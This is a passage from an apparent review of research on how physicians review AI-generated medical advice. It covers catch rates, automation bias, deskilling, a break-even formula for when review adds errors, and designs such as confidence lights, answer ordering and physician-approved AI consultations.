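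The AI tended to fail on cases that the pathologists also found hard. When the AI was wrong, the pathologists using it still got 26 of 120 readings right. Even if they had been right without AI in all 26, their accuracy without it on those 120 readings would have been only about a third, compared with 83% overall. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. In this trial, the AI and the pathologists often failed on the same cases. The 0.6% is good evidence that this AI seldom made a pathologist's reading worse, but it is not evidence that pathologists can catch its errors.

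The assisted pathologists also missed chances to benefit from the AI. Its predictions were right in 97.7% of readings and their diagnoses in 91.7%, so they must often have chosen a wrong diagnosis when the AI had shown them the right one.

### Comparing the catch rates

Six of these studies can be compared on how often reviewers caught the AI's errors. Qazi and colleagues' study cannot be included because its published scores do not show how many errors reviewers caught.

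| Material | Reviewers | How common the errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung slides | Pathologists | 2.3% of readings | 22% |
| Dermatology questions | Mostly dermatologists | 12.5% of answers | 34% |
| Replies to patients | Primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% |
| Research abstracts | Emergency and trauma physicians | Half of abstracts | 43% |
| Medical information | Junior clinicians | Not reported by Ashoo | 16% |
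| Discharge summaries | Emergency department clinicians | 44 errors in 58 drafts | 55% |

The meaning of "caught" varies between rows. For the slides and the dermatology questions, it means that the physician finished with the right answer. For the abstracts, it means only that the physician would not have acted on a false claim. That requires less knowledge, because an emergency doctor can reject a dubious abstract without knowing the true result, while a pathologist has to name the right tumour. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the reviewers by skill.

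Junior clinicians had the lowest catch rate, and in the mammography experiment the most experienced radiologists were the least swayed by wrong suggestions. Research on students is consistent with this. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

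Experienced physicians still miss many of the AI's errors. The most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and practising primary care physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty replies. Less experienced doctors also have more to gain from AI. In Guo and colleagues' trial, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points and senior ones 4.4. The doctors whom AI helps most are probably also the least able to recognise its errors, as with questions outside a physician's specialty.

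The discharge summaries provide the clearest evidence that catch rates depend on the kind of error, because the same clinicians reviewed the same documents under the same conditions. They caught 82% of the unsupported additions but 27% of the wrong abbreviations. There were 22 errors of each kind, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is as wide as any between the studies in the table. A single catch rate for "AI errors" may therefore be of little use to a hospital unless its tool makes the same kinds of error as the one in the study.

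Most of these experiments tested whether physicians caught false statements or wrong answers, but most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which are harder to notice. The portal study included harmful omissions, but its average combines them with factual errors. Physicians might do worse than the table suggests when a treatment plan is otherwise correct but lacks one essential test.

It also matters whether researchers planted the errors or the AI made them itself. Researchers can plant an error in a case that most physicians would otherwise get right. An AI's own errors are more likely to fall on difficult cases, as they did in the lung trial and, to a lesser degree, in the dermatology study, where physicians were wrong at first on 48% of the questions CORA got wrong, compared with 29% of all questions. When physicians catch few of an AI's own errors, the reason may therefore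 be more that they don't know the right answer than that they aren't paying attention.

In the four studies where the share of wrong outputs is known, reviewers caught the smallest share of errors in the lung slides, where errors were rarest, and the largest share in the abstracts, where errors were most common. Reviewers may be more alert when they keep finding mistakes. But the studies also differ in the task, the reviewers and what counted as "caught", so four results aren't enough to separate these influences.

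Even if the frequency of errors doesn't affect how carefully physicians check drafts, it affects how many errors reach patients. Suppose physicians miss two-thirds of faulty drafts. If 4 of every 18 drafts are faulty, as in the portal study, about 15 of every 100 messages will reach patients with an error. If only 2 of every 100 drafts are faulty, slightly more than one will. An experiment with 20 physicians needs many errors to measure how often they miss them, so its results don't show how often patients receive bad advice in practice.

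The discharge trial, the only one with real patients, had the highest overall catch rate. A clinician who has just examined a child is well placed to notice a symptom the child never had, whereas a physician in a simulation has only the written case. Clinicians also know that signing a real document has consequences. But real work brings interruptions and a queue of other patients, and the trial's clinicians signed documents with 16 wrong abbreviations. The trial also used different errors from the simulations, so its higher rate may have little to do with the setting. To find out, researchers would have to give the same clinicians the same kinds of error in both settings.

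## Why do errors get past the physician?

A physician may miss an AI's error because she barely read the answer, or because she read it and it convinced her. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines such as autopilots, use *complacency* to mean checking a machine's output too little and *automation bias* to mean giving it too much weight in a decision.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, notes that most definitions describe a person who is supposed to watch an automated system but checks it less often than she should, so a failure gets through. Automation bias, however, can affect someone who is paying attention.

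Suppose a doctor has 30 AI-drafted discharge notes to sign. If she signs the last ten unread, she is complacent. If she reads a note that says "pneumonia" and it primes her to see pneumonia in a hazy X-ray, she is showing automation bias. Her signature looks the same in both cases, and researchers who count only missed errors can't distinguish them. Making her read every note would prevent the complacency but might not reduce the bias.

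### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to whichever answer comes first. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had 265 physicians diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong, and 42% of the internists and emergency physicians misdiagnosed both of those cases, as did 28% of the radiologists.

Wrong suggestions were especially harmful when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where physicians often miss things. Gaube and colleagues think the suggestion may have led physicians to look for features that fitted it. A doctor who already has a plausible diagnosis has less reason to search these easily missed areas.

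Everyone in that experiment saw the suggestion first, so it can't show whether the order mattered. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes better evidence. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment deferred to it more. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in the dermatology study described earlier answered before they saw the AI's advice and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

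### Falling vigilance when errors are rare

AHRQ warns that clinicians may check less carefully over time if an AI system rarely makes mistakes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which researchers varied an automated system's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often. But even with an unreliable system, they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

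If a tool is wrong once in 50 answers and a doctor asks it ten questions a day, then in a five-day week she will, on average, check 49 sound answers to find one bad one. If she misses the bad one, she may never hear about it, so she comes to believe from experience that checking is a waste of time. A good record on ordinary patients is also weak evidence that the tool will be right about unusual ones. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system can answer just as confidently about a patient unlike any in its training data, and a busy clinician may not question it.

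Falling vigilance probably explains little of what physicians missed in the experiments described earlier, because the sessions were short and most contained many errors. Primary care physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts when 4 of every 18 were faulty. If vigilance falls when errors are rare, physicians may miss an even larger share in everyday practice.

### Too little time

Checking takes time that physicians need for other work. Suppose a physician receives 40 AI-drafted replies a day. Skimming each one for 30 seconds takes 20 minutes, while comparing each with the chart for three minutes takes two hours. If she could have written each reply herself in three minutes, careful checking takes up all the time the tool was supposed to save.

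According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. This makes time pressure a plausible cause, but more time alone may not solve the problem. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

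### What the answer leaves out

Prescribing software is well suited to testing omissions because researchers can switch off a warning that should have appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports such an experiment. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a real error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no software. Most of these errors were serious, and some could have been lethal.

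When prescribing software raises no alert, people seem to assume there is no problem, whereas without software they know they have to check for themselves. Interruptions may make this worse. Study participants made more errors by missing problems the software hadn't flagged than by following false alerts, but the difference was statistically significant only when researchers interrupted them during simple tasks.

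An LLM's treatment plan can give the same false reassurance. It may contain eight sensible steps and lack a ninth. Omissions made up most of the severe errors on the NOHARM benchmark. AHRQ also points to the *generation effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. AHRQ suggests that doctors who let an AI scribe write their notes may recall less about their patients. If so, they will be less likely to notice that a plan ignores something the patient told them.

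### A synthesis with sound citations

Even a physician who opens every citation can miss an error in how the AI combined them. In an invented case, an 84-year-old man on dialysis has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. An AI tool recommends a blood thinner and claims that he will bleed less on it than on warfarin, an older drug. It cites a guideline that recommends the new drug for atrial fibrillation and a trial in which patients bled less on it. Both sources exist, and the tool reports both accurately. But the trial excluded people on dialysis, so neither source supports the claim that this patient will bleed less.

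To find the gap, the doctor has to look up who took part in the trial. She also has to check whether the tool left out a study with conflicting results, which she can't learn from the links it provides. Checking both means doing the literature search she had hoped to avoid.

Some outputs are much easier to check than others. With an electrocardiogram, a doctor can look at the tracing of the heart's electrical activity and judge the rhythm herself. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in about a quarter of cases. 10% ended in unnecessary drugs, but clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses. Physicians caught a much smaller share of the errors in most of the tasks compared earlier, though the studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

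Explanations can make an AI's errors harder to catch, even though they should make its advice easier to check. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, a weighted net gain of about 3.3 points. Khanna and colleagues attribute the losses to explanations that were equally persuasive whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Explanations could therefore improve a hospital's decisions on average while making its doctors worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

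Physicians may also check an AI's conclusion against evidence the AI has already used. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary infection. Some physicians saw a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool together with the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test. Even when told that the prediction already took the dipstick result into account, the physicians treated that result as new evidence. They were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after seeing a positive prediction and a positive dipstick than after seeing a positive prediction alone.

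### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also misleads physicians, so the fall in scores in the trial by Qazi and colleagues may not be specific to machines. The trial does not rule this out, because it compared only sound and flawed advice from ChatGPT, and nobody received the same flawed advice from a person.

To find out whether physicians defer more to AI than to people, researchers would have to give them identical advice, some of it wrong, and randomly attribute it to an AI system or an experienced colleague. Wrong advice that reduced accuracy equally in both cases would mean that physicians were deferring to advice in general, while a larger reduction when it was attributed to AI would mean that they were giving the AI extra trust. Adding a group that received no advice would show whether the flawed advice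 was worse than none.

Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice on X-rays, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Human experts had written all of it. Both radiologists and non-radiologists were far less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the supposed source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but wrong advice still misled them.

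Huang and colleagues found that physicians gave less weight to an AI prediction than to a familiar test. They randomly presented the same kind of result as coming from either an AI or a dipstick, and told physicians that both were equally accurate. Physicians changed their estimate of the chance of infection 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third practically ignored it.

On this evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that the AI label isn't what misleads physicians. However, neither experiment used a chatbot. To test the label fairly, Gaube and colleagues had to keep the wording constant, so they could not test whether an LLM's long, fluent answers are more persuasive than a colleague's passing remark.

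The objection also doesn't make the errors in Qazi and colleagues' trial less dangerous. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague. The colleague can also say how sure she is. An AI tool may give its answer before the doctor has formed a view. A popular tool can also repeat the same mistake to thousands of doctors, far more than the few who would ask any one colleague.

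### Patients who contradicted the AI

A physician who accepts a wrong recommendation might still notice the error from her patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were practising doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. In fact, the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

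In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): received the drug | 89% | 56% | |
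| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): received the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped to hide the error. They treated more of the patients with the high-sensitivity label, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To detect the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate regardless of label.

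That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where recoveries were equally common in both groups. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated and saw about 13 of those 19 recover. Physicians still rated the drug as fairly effective, even for patients the AI had said would respond poorly. This part of the mistake may have little to do with AI, since people often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened without it.

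As in the dispute over ChatGPT, no group received the same classification from a human source. In an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same mistakes even though they weren't explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. That again suggests that the label "AI" isn't essential to the effect.

The physicians also had some reason to defer to the system. They knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that following an official classification can be sensible when so much is uncertain. A doctor in practice would know more about her patients, but she would also wait weeks for results that these participants got immediately, and she would rarely see 60 similar cases in a row.

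### Loss of skill

To catch an AI's error, a physician must be able to do at least part of the task without the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether that ability declines. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others.

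One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubts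 that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

Lost skill may not fully explain the study's results. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, they should have found adenomas with it at least as often as before. The workload or the mix of patients may have lowered detection in all examinations, or doctors may have searched less carefully every time once they were used to the AI's markings. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was on.

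Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder reading in a letter with the same title as the study. They suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention from looking for growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as doctors can still cope when the AI is off or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own work hypothesis-generating.

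A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
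| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors seemed to improve, but that gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The trial's small numbers make a modest change hard to detect, and improvement from many months of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

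The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is removed, but a hospital that keeps its AI would not benefit from that. Sánchez, whose review appeared in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the concern is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. Neither colonoscopy study measured how often doctors caught the AI's own mistakes.

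### When review adds errors

The causes described so far lead physicians to accept wrong advice. Physicians also reject correct advice, as many did in the Danish experiment, so whether review reduces errors depends on how often they make each mistake.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 (5%) are wrong, and a physician reviews them all. She corrects 60% of the wrong ones, a better rate than in most of the experiments described earlier, but replaces 5% of the right ones with something wrong. She therefore fixes 30 errors and introduces about 48, raising the total from 50 to about 68.

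If 20% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same physician corrects 120 of the 200 errors and misses 80. She also makes 40 of the 800 correct recommendations wrong, so the total number of errors falls from 200 to 120.

In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that the physician corrects and *s* the share of right ones that she spoils. The error rate after review is

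e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s.

Review breaks even when the errors removed equal the errors added, which means e × c = (1 − e) × s. Solving for *e* gives

e = s ÷ (s + c) = 0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 7.7%.

| Wrong before review, per 1,000 | Wrong ones left | Right ones spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 77 | 31 | 46 | 77 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

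When the AI's error rate is below 7.7%, this physician makes its recommendations worse on average. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she can mistakenly change.

Two of the studies described earlier allow a rough check. In the dermatology study, physicians ended with the right answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in about 10% of those where it was right. The break-even error rate for the AI is therefore about 24%. Its actual error rate was 12.5%, which is why the physicians would have done better by copying it. For the lung slides, the corresponding figures are about 22% and 7%. The break-even rate is again about 24%, far above that AI's error rate of 2.3%.

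The calculation assumes that all errors are equally severe. If the errors a physician fixes are on average 1.6 times as harmful as the ones she introduces, review at a 5% error rate already prevents as much harm as it causes. A physician who stops a few lethal doses but introduces a larger number of trivial errors does more good than harm.

It also assumes that *c* and *s* stay the same whatever the AI's error rate. If vigilance falls when errors are rare, *c* will fall too. A physician who corrects only 30% of the wrong recommendations at a 5% error rate ends up with about 83 errors instead of 68. But a physician who checks less may interfere less with good advice, which would lower *s*.

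The break-even point also applies only if each recommendation is either right or wrong. In treatment, a physician may replace one sound plan with another, and a strict rubric could count that as changing a right answer to a wrong one. The break-even point compares reviewed advice with unreviewed advice, so it doesn't show whether the physician would do better without the AI.

Both checks with real numbers come from tests in which the physician had little or no information that the AI lacked. At the bedside, a physician may know that the patient can't swallow tablets, or has already tried the drug and stopped taking it. Such knowledge should raise *c* and lower *s*, which would lower the break-even error rate.

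## Which ways of checking work better?

A better way of checking would help physicians correct more of the AI's wrong recommendations, or wrongly change fewer of its right ones, without taking much more of their time. Researchers have tried putting a warning beside the advice, changing whether the physician or the AI gives an opinion first, combining several physicians and models, having one model review another, and holding advice back until a physician approves it. Nearly all the tests used written cases or actors, and only the test of warnings included deliberately wrong advice.

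### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in which planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained to use LLMs worked through six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three recommendations contained a clinically significant planted error. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, a numerical rating of each recommendation, and a red, orange or green light.

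Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This probably means that more of them reached the right diagnosis, because most of the score depends on the final diagnosis. The most accurate final diagnosis earns 18 points and each other item earns a point or less, according to the version of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026), a site that tracks clinical trials.

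The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the warnings helped only in the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gain there was about 15 points. The average also includes the cases with sound recommendations, so even if the warnings led physicians to reject some good advice, they still helped overall.

Three models set the colour of the light, according to the trial's registration. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software takes the average. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green only if all three models are 100% confident. Suppose the stated accuracy is 80% and the AI has recommended three wrong diagnoses:

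| Wrong diagnosis | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models doubt it | 60% | 55% | 95% | 70% | Red |
| One model doubts it | 50% | 98% | 98% | 82% | Orange |
| No model doubts it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, one model detects a problem, but the average hides it. In the third, all the models make the same mistake, so the physician gets a green light for a wrong diagnosis and might be less careful than she would have been without the light.

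GPT-5.1 is rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1, so one of the three raters is not independent. This mattered less in the trial than it would in a clinic, because the researchers had planted the errors. The other models are also more likely to share an AI's own errors than planted ones, so the light would probably work less well in a clinic.

The threshold can also mislead. The same recommendation, with an average confidence of 85%, gets an orange light if ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 80% and a red light if it is 90%. If the models are highly confident about almost everything, the light will rarely turn red. Because green requires complete confidence from all three models, many sound answers will get an orange light, which physicians may learn to ignore.

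The trial tested the stated accuracy and the light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

### AI first or physician first

A physician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared using the AI before and after answering. They tested 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for collaboration. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could see the AI's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised those answers.

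| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders produced better results than ordinary references. The 75% comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI's, so some of that group's gain could come from taking a second look at the case. No group reconsidered its answers without AI for comparison.

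The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient. It also took about 10.5 minutes per case, compared with 11.5 for the other group. That time difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to a minute and a half when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

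Physicians scored higher in these results when they saw the AI's answer first, but a higher score doesn't mean that they caught more of its errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. Physicians who see its answer first end up right in 86 of those 90 and in 2 of the 10 where it is wrong, for a total of 88. Physicians who answer first end up right in 80 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, for a total of 85. The first group scores higher but misses eight of the AI's ten errors, while the second misses five.

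When the physician answers first, researchers can at least see what the AI changed. After physicians in the AI-second group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) applies the same idea to management plans. Physicians write a plan, see the AI's recommendation and may revise their plan. An LLM then sorts the revisions into useful additions, harmful edits and no change.

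Physicians who answer first can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's and the AI's answers in a sample of 58 cases. The AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it answered second, but only 3% of cases where it answered first. It sometimes followed the physician's answers despite instructions to disregard them. A physician who has made a mistake may then take the AI's agreement as confirmation. Software could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing her the result only after she has committed to that answer.

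### What the synthesis added

In both groups, the AI could combine its opinion with the physician's in a table that listed the candidate diagnoses, marked whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, and gave the evidence for and against. The physician could then question the AI about any of them. Unlike a separate list of AI diagnoses, such a table shows the physician where she and the AI disagree, and so which diagnoses to check.

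The trial can't isolate the table's effect because every group used it. Everett and colleagues instead point to the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring. Ordinary GPT-4 barely helped physicians in that trial, although the AI alone performed about equally well in both. The new arrangement is therefore a plausible reason for the larger gain. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The later trial also required everyone to put the case into the AI, which was optional in the earlier one.

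Talking with the AI seems to have mattered less than seeing its analysis. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed an answer. The AI failed to produce the table in 10% of AI-second cases.

### Groups of physicians and models

Another physician or model can catch an error only if they don't make the same one. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, measured how often physicians and models make the same errors. They used 40,762 physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the platform behind the studies of pooled diagnoses described earlier. Five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. A program then combined the ranked lists of diagnoses.

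Four of the five LLMs did better than the average physician, but adding a single physician's list improved the results of all five. The LLMs left the correct diagnosis off their five-diagnosis lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those missed cases, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%.

A hypothetical case shows why different errors help. A patient has tuberculosis. The AI ranks sarcoidosis first and tuberculosis second, while the physician ranks tuberculosis first and lung cancer second. If a first place earns one point and a second place half a point, tuberculosis wins with 1.5 points to sarcoidosis's 1. If the physician is replaced by a second AI that makes the same mistake as the first, sarcoidosis wins with 2 points to tuberculosis's 1, so the combined ranking repeats the mistake.

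Zöller and colleagues found that LLMs agreed with one another more than with physicians, and that the difference was largest when both answers were wrong. As with voting among physicians, a group gains little from members who tend to make the same errors. Five models may therefore be less useful than one model and one physician, even if each model is better than the physician.

Pairing a physician with an LLM still leaves many errors. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the LLMs listed it in 31% to 51% of those. So in roughly a quarter to a third of all cases, neither listed the correct diagnosis, and combining their lists could not have produced it.

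Each extra physician also takes time, some of which can be saved by asking a second physician only if the first disagrees with a group of models. If a diagnosis takes ten minutes and they disagree in 40% of cases, the average case takes 14 minutes of physician time, compared with 20 if two physicians see every case. This works only if agreement makes a diagnosis more likely to be right, which the data support to some extent. When a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they named the same disease less often than they did across all cases.

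The researchers formed these groups only in their calculations. No physician saw a group's answer and decided whether to accept it, so the study doesn't show that doctors would follow a group when it was right. The five models are also old. Physicians added least to the best one, and they may add even less to current models. The study covered diagnosis but not treatment, where a physician and a model can't simply pool their votes on a single answer.

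### One model in several roles

*AI Consilium*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests a group with much less variety. It imitates a hospital meeting in which several specialists discuss a difficult patient, but a single model plays all of them. The model chooses up to five specialist roles and writes a separate opinion in each. It then merges these into a report and votes in each role to accept the report or object. Acting as moderator, it revises the report in response to objections. After at most five rounds of voting, the model writes a final opinion.

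Eight models produced 3,040 final reports on 190 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An automated judge, calibrated against physicians' ratings, scored the reports from 0 to 3 on criteria such as factual accuracy, reasoning and safety. With a structured format, the final report scored higher than the main specialist's initial opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The largest gains were in setting priorities, sticking to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently.

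The discussion may not have caused these gains. The final report drew on several drafts and rounds of revision, and a model that revised its own answer as many times might have improved as much. *AI Consilium* cites a study of similar medical systems that found moderate gains in accuracy using more than ten times the computing. The choice of model also affected quality more than the format of the reports did.

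When one model plays all the specialists, their agreement is weak evidence that a report is right, because a model that produces a false diagnosis in the cardiologist role may well repeat it in the nephrologist role. GPT-5.6-Sol reached agreement in the fewest rounds and had the highest scores, but those scores came from GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model and one of the eight being compared. No physician used any of the reports to make a decision.

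### Models that review other models

Wu and colleagues used the NOHARM cases to compare self-review with review by a different model. In some tests a model revised its own answer. In others a second model revised it, or several models answered separately and another merged their answers. With the same final reviewer and team size, review of other models' work scored 2.6 points higher on average than self-review. The researchers think models from different developers make partly different errors, which a reviewer can catch.

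Adding models did not always help, and the quality of the final reviewer mattered more than the mix of developers. Suppose a draft plan contains eight of the ten steps a patient needs. A strong reviewer adds one missing step and keeps the rest, making nine, while a weak reviewer adds the same step but deletes two good ones, leaving seven. A hospital could therefore make its advice worse by having a cheap model do the final check on an expensive one.

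This kind of review is well suited to catching omissions, because a second model can add a missing blood test before the physician reads the plan, without taking any of her time. The traffic light also relies on models that check another model, but it shows the physician only how confident the checking models are, not which step is missing.

The gain of 2.6 points is modest, though, and LLMs made similar errors in the study by Zöller and colleagues, which suggests a limit to what more models can add. NOHARM's teams also received the same written case as the first model, so if the physician had left the patient's kidney disease out of her question, every model would have missed it.

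### Holding advice back until a physician approves it

In most of these designs, the AI advises a physician who is already treating the patient, but Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients itself, by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version that may ask questions but not give the patient a diagnosis or a plan. A separate part of the system screens each message for medical advice before the patient sees it.

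After the interview, AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no advice until the physician has decided. The physician can do this review hours later, so she doesn't have to be present during the interview.

The researchers tested AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The 20 supervising physicians didn't know who had done each interview. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Neither comparison group had training in this unusual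 way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them.

Supervising AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The times for full consultations come from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. In interviews, supervisors described the review as hard work, and AMIE's long notes may have made it harder.

Independent physicians rated the notes before and after the supervisors edited them, and found that the edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Some of those 13 may reflect differences in what the raters and supervisors wanted from a note. Still, the result matches what the break-even calculation predicts when a physician reviews an AI that is usually right.

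Supervisors did better with facts they could check. They consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or got wrong, and they often added tests or advice to seek more urgent care. Similarly, clinicians reviewing the emergency discharge summaries removed most of the unsupported statements. A physician can check a symptom against the transcript in seconds, but she can't settle a doubtful diagnosis that way, and this system didn't let supervisors ask the patient a quick question. They also read AMIE's diagnosis before forming their own, which makes anchoring more likely.

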